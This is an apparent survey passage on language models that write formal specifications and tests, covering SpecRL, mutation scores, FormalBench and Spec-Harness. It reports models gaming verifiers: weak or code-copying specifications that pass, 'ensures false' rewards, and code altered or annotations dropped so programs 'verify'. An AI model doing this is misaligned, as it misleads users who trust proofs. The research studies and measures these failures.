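The figure of 60 is probably somewhat high. Yan and colleagues put specifications in this group when they failed the subset check, and some failed because the comparison would not parse. One of their examples of a weak specification is also debatable. For a program that reads weather data, the model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero, while the reference allows any value from −273.15 upwards, even for humidity. The model's precondition fails the check because it is narrower, but a humidity of −200 makes no sense, so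 the reference seems to be at fault.

In another example, a program searches a square grid for a princess, marked `p`, and returns her position. The reference specification requires that the grid contain a `p` and guarantees that the returned square holds one. The model trained on the verdict alone wrote a specification that guarantees only that each coordinate lies between −1 and the edge of the grid. The model trained with the subset reward wrote one that also covers grids without a princess. Under its postcondition, (−1, −1) means the grid has no `p`, and if neither coordinate is −1, the returned square holds a `p`.

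Yan and colleagues call this specification strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed, it allows results like (−1, 3) for every grid, while the reference forbids them. Exactly one coordinate is −1, so neither clause applies. The specification should have failed the comparison under the two implications above. Yan and colleagues insert the comparison into the program itself, so Dafny may have used facts about the program's actual output to complete the proof.

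### SpecRL: counting the wrong outputs a specification rejects

The subset check is pass/fail, and a specification can pass it with obvious gaps. *SpecRL* replaces the check with a score. For each training program, a language model suggests inputs, the system runs the program to get the real outputs, and the language model proposes plausible wrong outputs. The reward depends on the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects. This resembles a mutation score, except that the mutants are single outputs.

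The developers illustrate it with a version of `Max` that returns −1 for an empty array. One candidate specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees that no item is larger than `m`. A stronger candidate drops that precondition and adds a guarantee that `m` is one of the items when the array is non-empty.

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | First candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
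| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[]` | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The last row shows how the test penalises narrow preconditions. A specification that excludes the empty array doesn't constrain the output for it, so it accepts 99. The stronger candidate also accepts 99 because it has no clause for the empty array. Adding one would raise its score.

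A candidate earns 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from the answer, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong pairs rejected. The two candidates above earn 0.625 and 0.875. The reward for rejecting wrong pairs counts only after verification, since otherwise `ensures false` would earn the full 0.50 by rejecting every output, right or wrong. When the developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for verification, it rejected 29.4% of the wrong pairs instead of 22.2%, but Dafny verified fewer of its programs than before reinforcement learning.

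The method `findItem`, which searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`, shows what the score adds. The reference specification requires a matching item to exist if `found` is true, but it doesn't constrain a false result. A program that always returned false would therefore pass, and the specification rejects only 2 of 8 wrong pairs. A model trained with a *Re:Form*-style reward added that `found` must be true if the *first* item matches. This specification earned full reward because it is stronger than the reference, but it rejects only 5 of the 8 pairs. The model trained with SpecRL wrote that `found` is true exactly when some item matches, which rejects all 8.

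The developers tested the models on 232 programs based on programming-contest problems, none of which they had used in training. These programs average 227 lines and almost six methods. Every model started from a *Re:Form* checkpoint trained only on worked examples.

| Parameters | Wrong pairs rejected at the start | With *Re:Form*-style reward | With SpecRL | Programs verified with SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
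| 0.5 billion | 16.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.8% | 19.5% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 17.1% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 8.0% |
| 7 billion | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 10.4% |

SpecRL did best at every size, and its lead over the *Re:Form*-style reward grew with model size. It also did better on the measure that the *Re:Form*-style reward optimises directly. At 7 billion parameters, 5.9% of its specifications were at least as strong as the reference, against 3.0% for the model trained with the *Re:Form*-style reward. SpecRL nearly doubled the number of verified programs from the starting point, while the *Re:Form*-style reward raised it by 44%. The developers attribute this to method calls, because a more precise specification for one method makes it easier to verify the methods that call it.

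Even the best of these models accepts about three quarters of the wrong outputs and verifies only one program in ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the two rewards also measure different things, one using tests and the other a reference.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* offers a cleaner comparison, on a task where the model receives a fixed specification and writes the code and proof. The reward is the weighted share of proof obligations the model meets, plus a bonus for a complete proof. The model trained with this reward verified 93.5% of unseen DafnyBench tasks, compared with 71.0% under a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise matching settings. When the model received the code and wrote only the proof, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points (76.7% against 75.2%).

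GRPO may explain why grading the reward helps in both settings. It compares each answer's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. A pass-or-fail reward can be 0 for every answer when the proof is difficult, or 1 for every answer when the reference is undemanding, like the one for `findItem`.

Tan found that fixed specifications can still be weak, and therefore repeated the training on the tasks that had passed the filter for faithful specifications. The reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247, compared with 0.581 on the original tasks, and then fell to 0.097. The difference from the original tasks must be partly because the filter removed the easiest ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the earlier score came from hacking.

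### What the rewards assume is correct

The subset reward can require only what the reference requires. Claude wrote the *Re:Form* references for existing code and revised them, up to ten times, until Dafny accepted them. The references were therefore selected by whether they passed the verifier, the same test that favours weak specifications in training. A wrong reference does more harm than a weak one, because it makes a faithful specification fail the check. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on a reference, but answer that their models sometimes write better specifications than Claude did, and that training could move on to stronger references as the models improve. But a stronger reference is not always more faithful, as the wrong formula in *AlphaVerus* shows.

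The subset check also can't help when there is no reference. In a small demonstration, Yan and colleagues gave their trained model a method that divides 100 by `x`. The model added the necessary precondition that `x` is not zero, and a second one that `x` divides 100 exactly. The second is unnecessary, since Dafny's integer division also works when there is a remainder, and it excludes almost every input. Dafny verified the result, and Yan and colleagues present it as a success.

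SpecRL needs no reference specification for its reward, but it treats the program's behaviour as the standard. This can penalise correct specifications when a task has several right answers. If a program may return either position of 7 in `[7, 7]` and returns the first, SpecRL can use the second as a wrong output, and a specification that correctly allows both loses reward. The tests also cover only cases the language model generated, and they work only for specifications that Dafny can execute. That requirement removed 17% of the otherwise usable training programs.

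Faulty programs are a more serious problem. Suppose `Max` mistakenly returned the last item of the list. For `[5, 1]`, SpecRL would record 1 as the real output and might well use 5, the correct answer, as an example of a wrong output. A specification that requires the last item would verify, reject every pair labelled wrong and earn the full reward of 1. A faithful specification would fail verification and earn 0.20. The developers acknowledge that their score measures how tightly a specification describes the program, not whether it matches what anyone intended.

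Models don't always copy a fault in this way. In the same demonstration, Yan and colleagues gave their model faulty methods for computing an absolute value and the maximum of two numbers. It wrote sensible postconditions for both, perhaps because the names `Abs` and `Max` indicated what the methods should do, and Dafny rejected the faulty code. SpecRL's reward would have given both answers 0.20, but it could have given 1 to a specification that copied the fault.

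## Specifications and tests written after seeing the code

The faulty methods in Yan and colleagues' demonstration were only a few lines long, and each method's name showed what it should do. Wang and colleagues studied the same risk on 903 faulty programs. They also gave each model the requirement, so it had the information it needed to notice the fault.

### Specifying a program that may be wrong

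The programs come from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems and the solutions people submitted. Wang and colleagues chose 500 problems and took at most one correct and two incorrect solutions to each, which gave 1,403 C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect. Every incorrect program gives a wrong answer on some test, and the researchers left out programs that crashed or ran out of time. The programs average 33 lines, and nearly four in five contain a loop. Contest solutions read input and print output, which doesn't suit Frama-C, so the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to help rewrite them as functions. They then reran the contest tests to check that the answers hadn't changed.

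GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received a requirement and a program and wrote a specification in ACSL, the language that Frama-C reads. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode and didn't tell them when a program was faulty. Frama-C then had 30 seconds to prove that the program met the specification.

For a faulty program, both faithful and wrong specifications can make the proof fail. To tell them apart, the researchers used E-ACSL, a Frama-C tool that turns a specification into checks that run along with the program and stop it at the first violation. They ran up to 40 contest tests per program, starting with the ones it got wrong, and computed two rates:

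- The *wrong-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checks let through.
- The *right-abort rate* is the share of right answers on which the checks stopped the program.

| Label | Frama-C proof | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Wrong-accept rate below 60% |
| Wrong | Fails | Wrong-accept rate of 60% or more |
| Weak | Succeeds | Wrong-accept rate of 60% or more, and right-abort rate of at most 10% |
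| Misled | Succeeds | Wrong-accept rate below 60%, or right-abort rate above 10% |
| Other | Either | Fewer than half the tests ran, or at least 60% of those timed out |

The rule for "misled" is odd because it can exclude a specification that repeats the program's bug. The faulty absolute value program `r := x` meets the misled specification `ensures r == x` on every input, so the wrong-accept rate is 100%, the right-abort rate is zero, and the table labels the specification as weak. To count as misled, a specification has to stop the program on some tests even though Frama-C has proved that the program meets it. The proof covers every allowed input, so these stops presumably come mostly from inputs that the precondition excludes.

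Human labels are therefore the better evidence on this point. People examined 50 specifications from each model and labelled 48 misled and 27 weak in total. Their agreement with the automatic labels was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.51 and 0.57, or between 0.67 and 0.72 without the "other" cases. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers had used the same human labels to set the thresholds.

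The label "correct" is also rough. The rule for assigning it ignores the right-abort rate, so an infeasible specification that rejects every output would qualify. In practice, though, the tests seem to have been too strict. People judged 41 of the 150 specifications correct, while the tests labeled only 29 correct. The gap was largest for GPT-5.5, with 15 correct according to people and 7 according to the tests.

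### How often a faulty program passed

The table shows what happened to the 903 faulty programs.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model wrote a specification labelled correct for about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the others but did little better overall, partly because it tended to define auxiliary functions and axioms that the runtime checks couldn't handle. Many of its 303 specifications labelled "other" may be correct.

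A false acceptance occurs when Frama-C proves that a faulty program meets its specification. The specification is then labelled either misled or weak. There were 33 false acceptances for GPT-5.5 (3.7% of the faulty programs), 83 for GPT-5.4-mini (9.2%) and 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro (7.6%). Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model, but the labels are uncertain enough that DeepSeek's split of 36 to 33 is close to a tie.

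These rates are less reassuring than they look, because someone who relies on the verifier mostly cares about the proofs that succeed, and few attempts succeed. With the same inputs, Frama-C proved only 126 of the 500 *correct* programs using GPT-5.5's specifications, 73 using GPT-5.4-mini's and 78 using DeepSeek-v4-pro's. Together, the two sets of rates imply that if half the programs in a batch were faulty, about 13% of the successful proofs using GPT-5.5's specifications would be for faulty programs, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

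False acceptances are also rare partly because Frama-C can prove so little about programs with loops. Only 193 of the 903 faulty programs have no loop, but they account for 127 of the 185 false acceptances. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through a third of these loop-free programs. For programs with nested loops, the three models together produced 5 false acceptances in 921 attempts on faulty programs, but only 6 successful proofs in 516 attempts on correct ones. Better provers would probably raise both numbers.

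Wang and colleagues compared this pipeline with HoarePrompt, in which a language model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point of the program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. In a test on 200 of the problems, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of faulty ones, so it was about 14 times as likely to accept a correct program as a faulty one. For a Frama-C proof against GPT-5.5's specification, the ratio was about 7. HoarePrompt also had the better ratio with the other two models. A formal proof was therefore weaker evidence here than a language model's informal judgment, because the proof depended on a specification that a model had written in one attempt.

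### Why a copied specification is easier to prove

Withholding the code would stop a model from copying it, but it also makes the proof harder. Wang and colleagues measured this on the 500 correct programs, using three specifications per program, one written by each model.

| What the model received | Specifications that verified |
|---|---|
| Code only | 341 of 1,500 (22.7%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) |
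| Requirement and function signature | 139 of 1,500 (9.3%) |

It seems strange that adding the requirement should make things worse. One of their examples shows how it can. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus on a square grid. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. The counts are 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on, and the program computes them with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote this specification (slightly shortened):

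```
requires 0 <= n <= 32768
ensures  \result == 2*n*(n-1)+1
```

The postcondition is the program's own formula, so the proof is immediate. Even the precondition reflects the code, since 32,768 is the largest `n` for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer. The requirement does not cover a rhombus of order 0, but under this specification it has one cell.

When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it defined the count the way the requirement does:

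```
rc(1) == 1
rc(n) == rc(n-1) + 4*(n-1)     for n >= 2
ensures \result == rc(n)
```

Now Frama-C has to show that the formula and the step-by-step definition agree for every `n`. A person can do this by induction. If the formula is right for n − 1, the next count is 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1), which simplifies to 2n(n − 1) + 1. The solvers that Frama-C calls don't find induction proofs like this by themselves, so verification failed even though the program was correct and the specification looks better.

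Suppose the programmer had written 2n² − 1 by mistake, which is right for order 1 but gives 7 cells instead of 5 for order 2. A specification copied from the code would contain the same formula, so the program would verify just as quickly, but it would fail against the step-by-step definition. The copied specification is easy to prove because it resembles the program, and that resemblance also makes it useless for finding mistakes. A higher verification rate on correct programs is therefore a poor reason to prefer specifications written from code.

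The 9.3% for models that saw only the requirement and signature may understate the quality of their postconditions. Loop invariants refer to the program's variables, so a model that hasn't seen the loop can't write them. With this input, Frama-C verified only 5 of 663 specifications for programs with single loops and none for programs with nested loops. Someone could add the invariants later, after seeing the code, without changing the postconditions.

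Writing specifications independently of the code is also easier if one doesn't require a complete proof. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had models write preconditions and postconditions for 164 small Python tasks from the description and signature, without the code. They checked the results with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate a specification and often can't prove that there are none. A specification passed if CrossHair found no violation by the correct program within 60 seconds, and no input that the specification wrongly allowed. GPT-5's specifications passed 81.1% of the time. Using these specifications, CrossHair caught 73% of a set of faulty programs.

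The comparison with the 9.3% is loose because the tasks, languages and models differ, and passing a one-minute search for violations is much easier than proving there are none. It does suggest that models can write reasonable specifications without seeing the code, and that much of the difficulty in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from the proofs. But Richter and Wehrheim's specifications also had gaps. Only about 30% of the GPT-5 specifications that passed allowed CrossHair to catch every faulty program for their task.

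### Repair guided by the verifier

If the program has a bug, a model that is shown the error message from a failed proof and asked to try again may revise a faithful specification until it matches the bug.

Wang and colleagues designed a workflow called RULER to reduce this risk. In the first stage, the model infers the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. In the second, it is also given the code, writes the full specification and revises it for up to three rounds using Frama-C's messages. Another language model acts as judge and decides after each round whether to continue. Earlier methods stopped once the proof succeeded, but RULER can also stop after a failed proof if the judge rates the specification as matching the requirement.

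| | Single prompt | RULER without repair | RULER with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs: specification verified | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) | 248 of 1,500 (16.5%) | 364 of 1,500 (24.3%) |
| Faulty programs: specification labelled correct | 676 of 2,709 (25.0%) | 680 of 2,709 (25.1%) | 799 of 2,709 (29.5%) |

Thinking about the requirement first made little difference by itself. Repair helped on both kinds of program, but for faulty ones the gain seems to come mostly from fixing syntax. With repair, GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, wrote 676 valid specifications instead of 490. But the share of valid specifications that were correct fell for all three models, from 45.3% to 43.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 42.7% to 37.6% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and from 32.3% to 29.7% for GPT-5.5.

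GPT-5.5 is the most worrying case, since it was the strongest of the three. On correct programs, repair raised its verified specifications from 110 to 166. On faulty programs, its correct specifications peaked after the first round of repair and ended at 251, down from 256 before repair, so the judge evidently let repair run too long. The numbers of wrong, misled and weak specifications didn't fall consistently with further rounds either.

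### Tests written after the code

Wang and colleagues didn't compare their specifications of the faulty programs with ones written from the requirement alone, so it is unclear how many of the misled specifications were due to seeing the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) makes this comparison for ordinary tests, which consist of an input and an expected output.

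They took Python programming tasks from three standard benchmarks and had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write ten solutions to each. They kept the solutions that gave wrong answers, except those that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Where several faulty solutions to a task remained, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults are fairly subtle. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

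Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. A second setup imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant, in which the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier answer and the user then asked for tests. Detection fell to about 14%, with every model dropping by between 7.9 and 17.7 percentage points.

The researchers also showed the models the description and the code together in a fresh conversation. This lowered detection by 13.2 points on average compared with showing the description alone. Showing only the code lowered it by another 1.9 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant for any model. Once the models could see the code, they made little use of the description.

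Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step, summarize the code first or check its own tests didn't help. The models didn't write fewer or less thorough tests when they saw the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-checking prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

Konstantinou and colleagues counted how often a test ran the program on an input where its output differed from the reference solution's, whatever output the test expected. Tests written with the code in view often did this more than tests written from the description, but they detected fewer faults. The models that saw the code probably chose revealing inputs and then wrote down the wrong expected output, although the study didn't measure the correctness of expected outputs directly.

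On one benchmark, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions alone detected between 10.6 and 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description plus the code. The researchers made the descriptions vaguer in three ways to test the objection that benchmark descriptions are unusually clear, and that a model given a vague description needs the code to understand the task.

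### Copying the code and keeping what passes

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives two reasons why a generated test can protect a fault. The model may mistake what the code does for what it is meant to do, and the test-generation tool may keep only the tests that pass.

The second reason can't explain Konstantinou and colleagues' result, because the models in their study could repair tests that wouldn't compile but couldn't change a test because it failed. Nor can it explain the misled specifications that Wang and colleagues got from a single prompt, since those models never saw a verdict from Frama-C. Copying the code probably accounts for much of both results. The evidence for this is stronger for tests, because only Konstantinou and colleagues compared the same faults with and without the code.

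Charoosaei and colleagues studied a setting where both causes operate. They planted small faults in 145 past code changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and kept only the faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before and after each faulty change and wrote a test for the new code, with up to six turns to make it pass. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal test-generation tool would have discarded these because they still failed after the last turn.

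In one SciPy example, the planted fault reverses a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raises an error. The generated test passes only if the error occurs. A developer who later fixes the fault will see this test fail and may conclude that the fix broke something. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still accepted their fault at the end of the project histories that the researchers followed. The faults were artificial and the model had no separate statement of the change's purpose, so these rates may not carry over to other settings.

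Repairing a specification until it verifies selects for agreement with the code, just as repairing a test until it passes does. A specification copied from the code is also easier to prove, as in the rhombus example, whereas a test takes the same effort to run whichever output it expects. If the two settings are otherwise alike, verifier-guided repair should favour copied specifications more strongly than test repair favours copied outputs, but nobody seems to have measured this.

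Other experiments suggest that language models tend to copy in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science and code together with a wrong draft solution. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 points, and telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't eliminate the drop. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, answers written after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more than answers written without it did. Stronger models lost less accuracy. On a set of competition problems, one wrong draft reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%.

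*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that when older models were given a description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests they generated had the right expected output, compared with 47.1% when the code was incorrect. In a separate comparison, replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered accuracy by 17.1 points if the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points if the model had written it. The results varied a great deal between models, so this is weak evidence that a model's own code misleads it less, but it gives no support to the idea that models are especially biased towards their own code.

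If copying is the main problem, it makes sense to use the code only for the parts that need it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does this for tests in its experiments. It takes inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ, then has a model write the expected output from the description without seeing the faulty code. In practice there is no correct program to compare against, but inputs can be derived from the code in other ways. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) also withheld the code, using real bugs in Java programs, and the models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the buggy programs. For formal specifications, the equivalent would be to fix the postcondition before the model sees the code and let it add only loop invariants afterwards. RULER comes close, but its second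 stage can still rewrite the postcondition.

However, withholding the code doesn't make the test writer independent of the programmer. In Konstantinou and colleagues' best setup, the tests still missed about three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected for subtle ones. Each fault had also come from a model working from the task description, and a model that misreads a description when it writes the code can misread it again when it writes the tests. Preventing this common-mode failure may require a separate author for the tests as well as withholding the code.

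## Measuring how much a specification rules out: mutation scores and DafnyCert

A separate author can still write a specification that demands too little. One way to find out is to try the specification on wrong programs and count how many it rejects. *Mutation testing*, which engineers have long used to grade ordinary test suites, supplies the wrong programs by making one small, deliberate change to a working one. Each changed copy is a *mutant*. To grade a specification, a tool runs the verifier on every mutant while leaving the specification alone. A mutant that fails verification is *killed*, a mutant that verifies *survives*, and the *mutation score* is the share that the specification kills. (IronSpec does the reverse, changing the specification and keeping the program.)

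### Five mutants of `Max`

The method `Max` starts with `m := a[0]`, goes through the rest of the list, and sets `m := a[i]` whenever `a[i] > m`. The table shows whether Dafny verifies each of five mutants of `Max` under each of three postconditions, assuming the loop invariants contain only what each proof needs.

| Change | Effect | `true` | No item is larger than `m` | The same, and `m` is an item |
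|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | Returns the smallest item | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `m := a[i]` becomes `m := a[i] + 1` | Can return too large a number | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | None | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The loop starts at 0 instead of 1 | None | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| `i := i + 1` becomes `i := i - 1` | The loop runs backwards | Killed | Killed | Killed |
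| **Mutation score** | | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The second mutant is the useful one because it shows that the partial postcondition doesn't require `m` to come from the list. For `[1, 2]`, the mutant returns 3, which the postcondition allows because no item is larger than 3. Running the mutant on a single example might not reveal the problem. For `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]`, `m` changes from 3 to 5 when the loop reaches the 4 and stays there because the last item is no larger, so the mutant happens to return the right answer.

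The exact postcondition scores only 60% because two of the mutants are correct. Replacing `>` with `>=` makes the program copy a number over an equal number, and starting the loop at 0 makes it compare the first item with itself. These *equivalent mutants* compute the same result as the original, so a good specification should accept them. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% may mean that the specification is weak or just that some mutants are equivalent.

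The empty postcondition has the opposite problem. It scores 20% although it rejects nothing, because Dafny requires that every loop ends and that `i`, typed as a natural number, never becomes negative. The proof can also distort the score. If the programmer had written the invariant `1 <= i <= |a|` when `i <= |a|` was enough, the mutant whose loop starts at 0 would break the invariant and Dafny would reject it. The exact specification would then score 80% without having changed. Some mutants also fail verification because the solver runs out of time on a true statement.

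*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) measured how much work equivalent mutants cause in practice. The tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. Excluding mutants that didn't compile or timed out, the average program's specification killed 82%. More than 30,000 mutants survived. The researchers picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 survivors in methods that had a postcondition. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 exposed a real weakness, and the researchers couldn't decide about the other 50. The 77 came from only five weak specifications, and finding those five took one person eight hours.

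All five were easy for a reader to overlook. One method inserts a value into a search tree, but its specification guarantees only that the result is a valid search tree, not that it contains the value. Another method should return the items that two arrays have in common. Its specification requires only that every returned item be in both arrays, so if the block that adds items to the result is deleted, the program always returns an empty list and still verifies.

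*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* avoids equivalent mutants by using a mutant only if it comes with an input on which its output differs from the original program's. That input and the mutant's wrong output form a test pair that a good specification should reject. *SpecRL* uses similar pairs for its reward. But each pair covers very little. As *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) acknowledges, killing a mutant this way shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output that somebody observed.

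### FormalBench's completeness rate

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, used mutation to grade specifications that language models wrote for existing code. Their benchmark, FormalBench, has 700 Java programs. The models wrote specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which puts preconditions and postconditions into comments, and the verifier was OpenJML. For a specification g and a program r, they define the *completeness rate* as

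CR(g, r) = (mutants of r for which OpenJML's verdict on g is anything other than "ok") / (all mutants of r)

Because "anything other than ok" counts as a detection, a timeout counts the same as a proof that the mutant breaks the postcondition.

Le-Cong and colleagues dealt with equivalent mutants better than most. They ran a tool that filters them out, then checked 232 of the remaining mutants by hand and found only 3 equivalent ones. They also compared the rate with human judgment on 20 specifications. It averaged 0.91 for the 8 that people considered complete and 0.77 for the 12 they considered incomplete. The difference is in the right direction, but an incomplete specification can evidently still score quite high.

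The models' completeness rates cover few specifications, because a specification gets a rate only if the original program verifies against it. DeepSeek-V3 with its best prompt had a rate of 89.6%, but OpenJML verified only 16.6% of its specifications, the highest share of any model. CodeLlama had a rate of 100% with a plain prompt, but only 0.1% of the benchmark was verified, which can only be one program. The models mostly succeeded on programs without loops, so the averages describe the easier programs in the benchmark.

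### Checking preconditions and postconditions separately

Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026), in *VeriAct*, object that a single score doesn't help anyone repair a specification. Their example is `changeCase`, a Java method that turns capitals into small letters and the reverse, and returns every other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it, and OpenJML accepted it:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
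ensures  (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

For the input `b`, the postcondition allows any capital letter, and for `B` it allows any character. The precondition excludes digits and most punctuation, even though the method handles them correctly. This inadequate specification has a completeness rate of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an empty specification and 0.94 for an exact one.

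So the rate ranks the three specifications correctly. The 0.09 must come from proofs that failed for some reason other than the specification, since an empty specification has nothing to violate. The highest rate is probably 0.06 short of 1 because of equivalent mutants. For instance, the program gives its result variable a starting value that it always overwrites, so changing that value would have no effect. But a developer or an AI agent can't tell from the 0.36 that the postcondition needs to be stricter and the precondition looser.

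Misu and colleagues also examined the source of the detections for the 55 specifications in a sample whose completeness rate could be computed. Only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, while 32% came from timeouts and 40% from other verification failures in the mutated code. The rate still agreed with human ratings of completeness better than the researchers' own measure did on those specifications, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.45. Its drawback is that it doesn't show the specification's author which clause to fix.

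Their alternative, Spec-Harness, leaves the program alone and changes values. It replaces the body of the method with a stub that fixes one input and one output, and asks OpenJML whether the specification accepts the pair. OpenJML gets two statements to prove, one that the specification accepts the pair and one that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the pair doesn't count. A timeout therefore never counts as a detection, although leaving pairs out can still move the score in either direction. Four measures come out of this:

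| Measure | What it counts | The model's specification of `changeCase` |
|---|---|---|
| Post-correctness | Right outputs that the specification accepts | Accepts `B` for `b`, as it should |
| Post-completeness | Wrong outputs that it rejects | Accepts `C` for `b`, so it is too weak |
| Pre-correctness | Working inputs that the precondition admits | Excludes `!`, so it is too narrow |
| Pre-completeness | Inputs that make the program fail and that the precondition excludes | Undefined, since no character makes the method fail |

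The right outputs come from running a reference program. Spec-Harness then makes up to five wrong outputs from each right one. For integers, it adds or subtracts 1 or 2, or substitutes 0. If the precondition excludes an input, the specification doesn't restrict the output for that input, so the wrong outputs count as accepted. An author therefore can't raise post-completeness by narrowing the precondition.

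Misu and colleagues applied this to 14,934 specifications that OpenJML had accepted. Two older tools and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had produced them. About 23% of the accepted outputs had no postcondition, and in nearly 6% the model had altered the code. In the most extreme case, one combination of model and prompt "verified" 255 programs by returning each one without annotations. Only 40.1% of the accepted specifications rejected at least three quarters of the wrong outputs, and 35.6% also accepted at least three quarters of the right ones.

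Houdini, one of the older tools, shows why preconditions need their own measure. It generates many candidate clauses from templates and discards those the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rate, 94% on the smaller of two benchmarks, but only 2% of its specifications there met both three-quarter thresholds. A verifier assumes preconditions, so it never refutes them, and Houdini's accumulated until they contradicted each other. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input in the tests.

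Misu and colleagues then gave the scores to coding agents as feedback. Each agent had ten tool calls per task. Agents could use the verifier in both conditions but received the scores in only one. The table counts a specification as adequate if it verifies and meets both three-quarter thresholds on test pairs the agent never saw.

| Agent | Benchmark | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores |
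|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | SpecGenBench | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Codex (gpt-6.1-sol) | SpecGenBench | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| VeriAct (gpt-6.1-sol) | SpecGenBench | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | FormalBench sample | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex (gpt-6.1-sol) | FormalBench sample | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct (gpt-6.1-sol) | FormalBench sample | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

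Without mutation scores, even an agent using a recent model and guided only by the verifier produced roughly 3 to 3.5 accepted specifications on the FormalBench sample for every adequate one. Adding the scores helped in every case, although the gain was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Agents also completed fewer proofs with the scores, because a stricter postcondition is harder to verify in ten calls. That seems a good trade, since people do mistake empty specifications for guarantees, which doesn't happen with failed proofs.

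Spec-Harness is still a rough measure. It uses five test pairs per program, and its verdicts on whether specifications were adequate matched those of two human raters in 67 of 100 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which the combined verdict doesn't take into account.

### Calling the method twice

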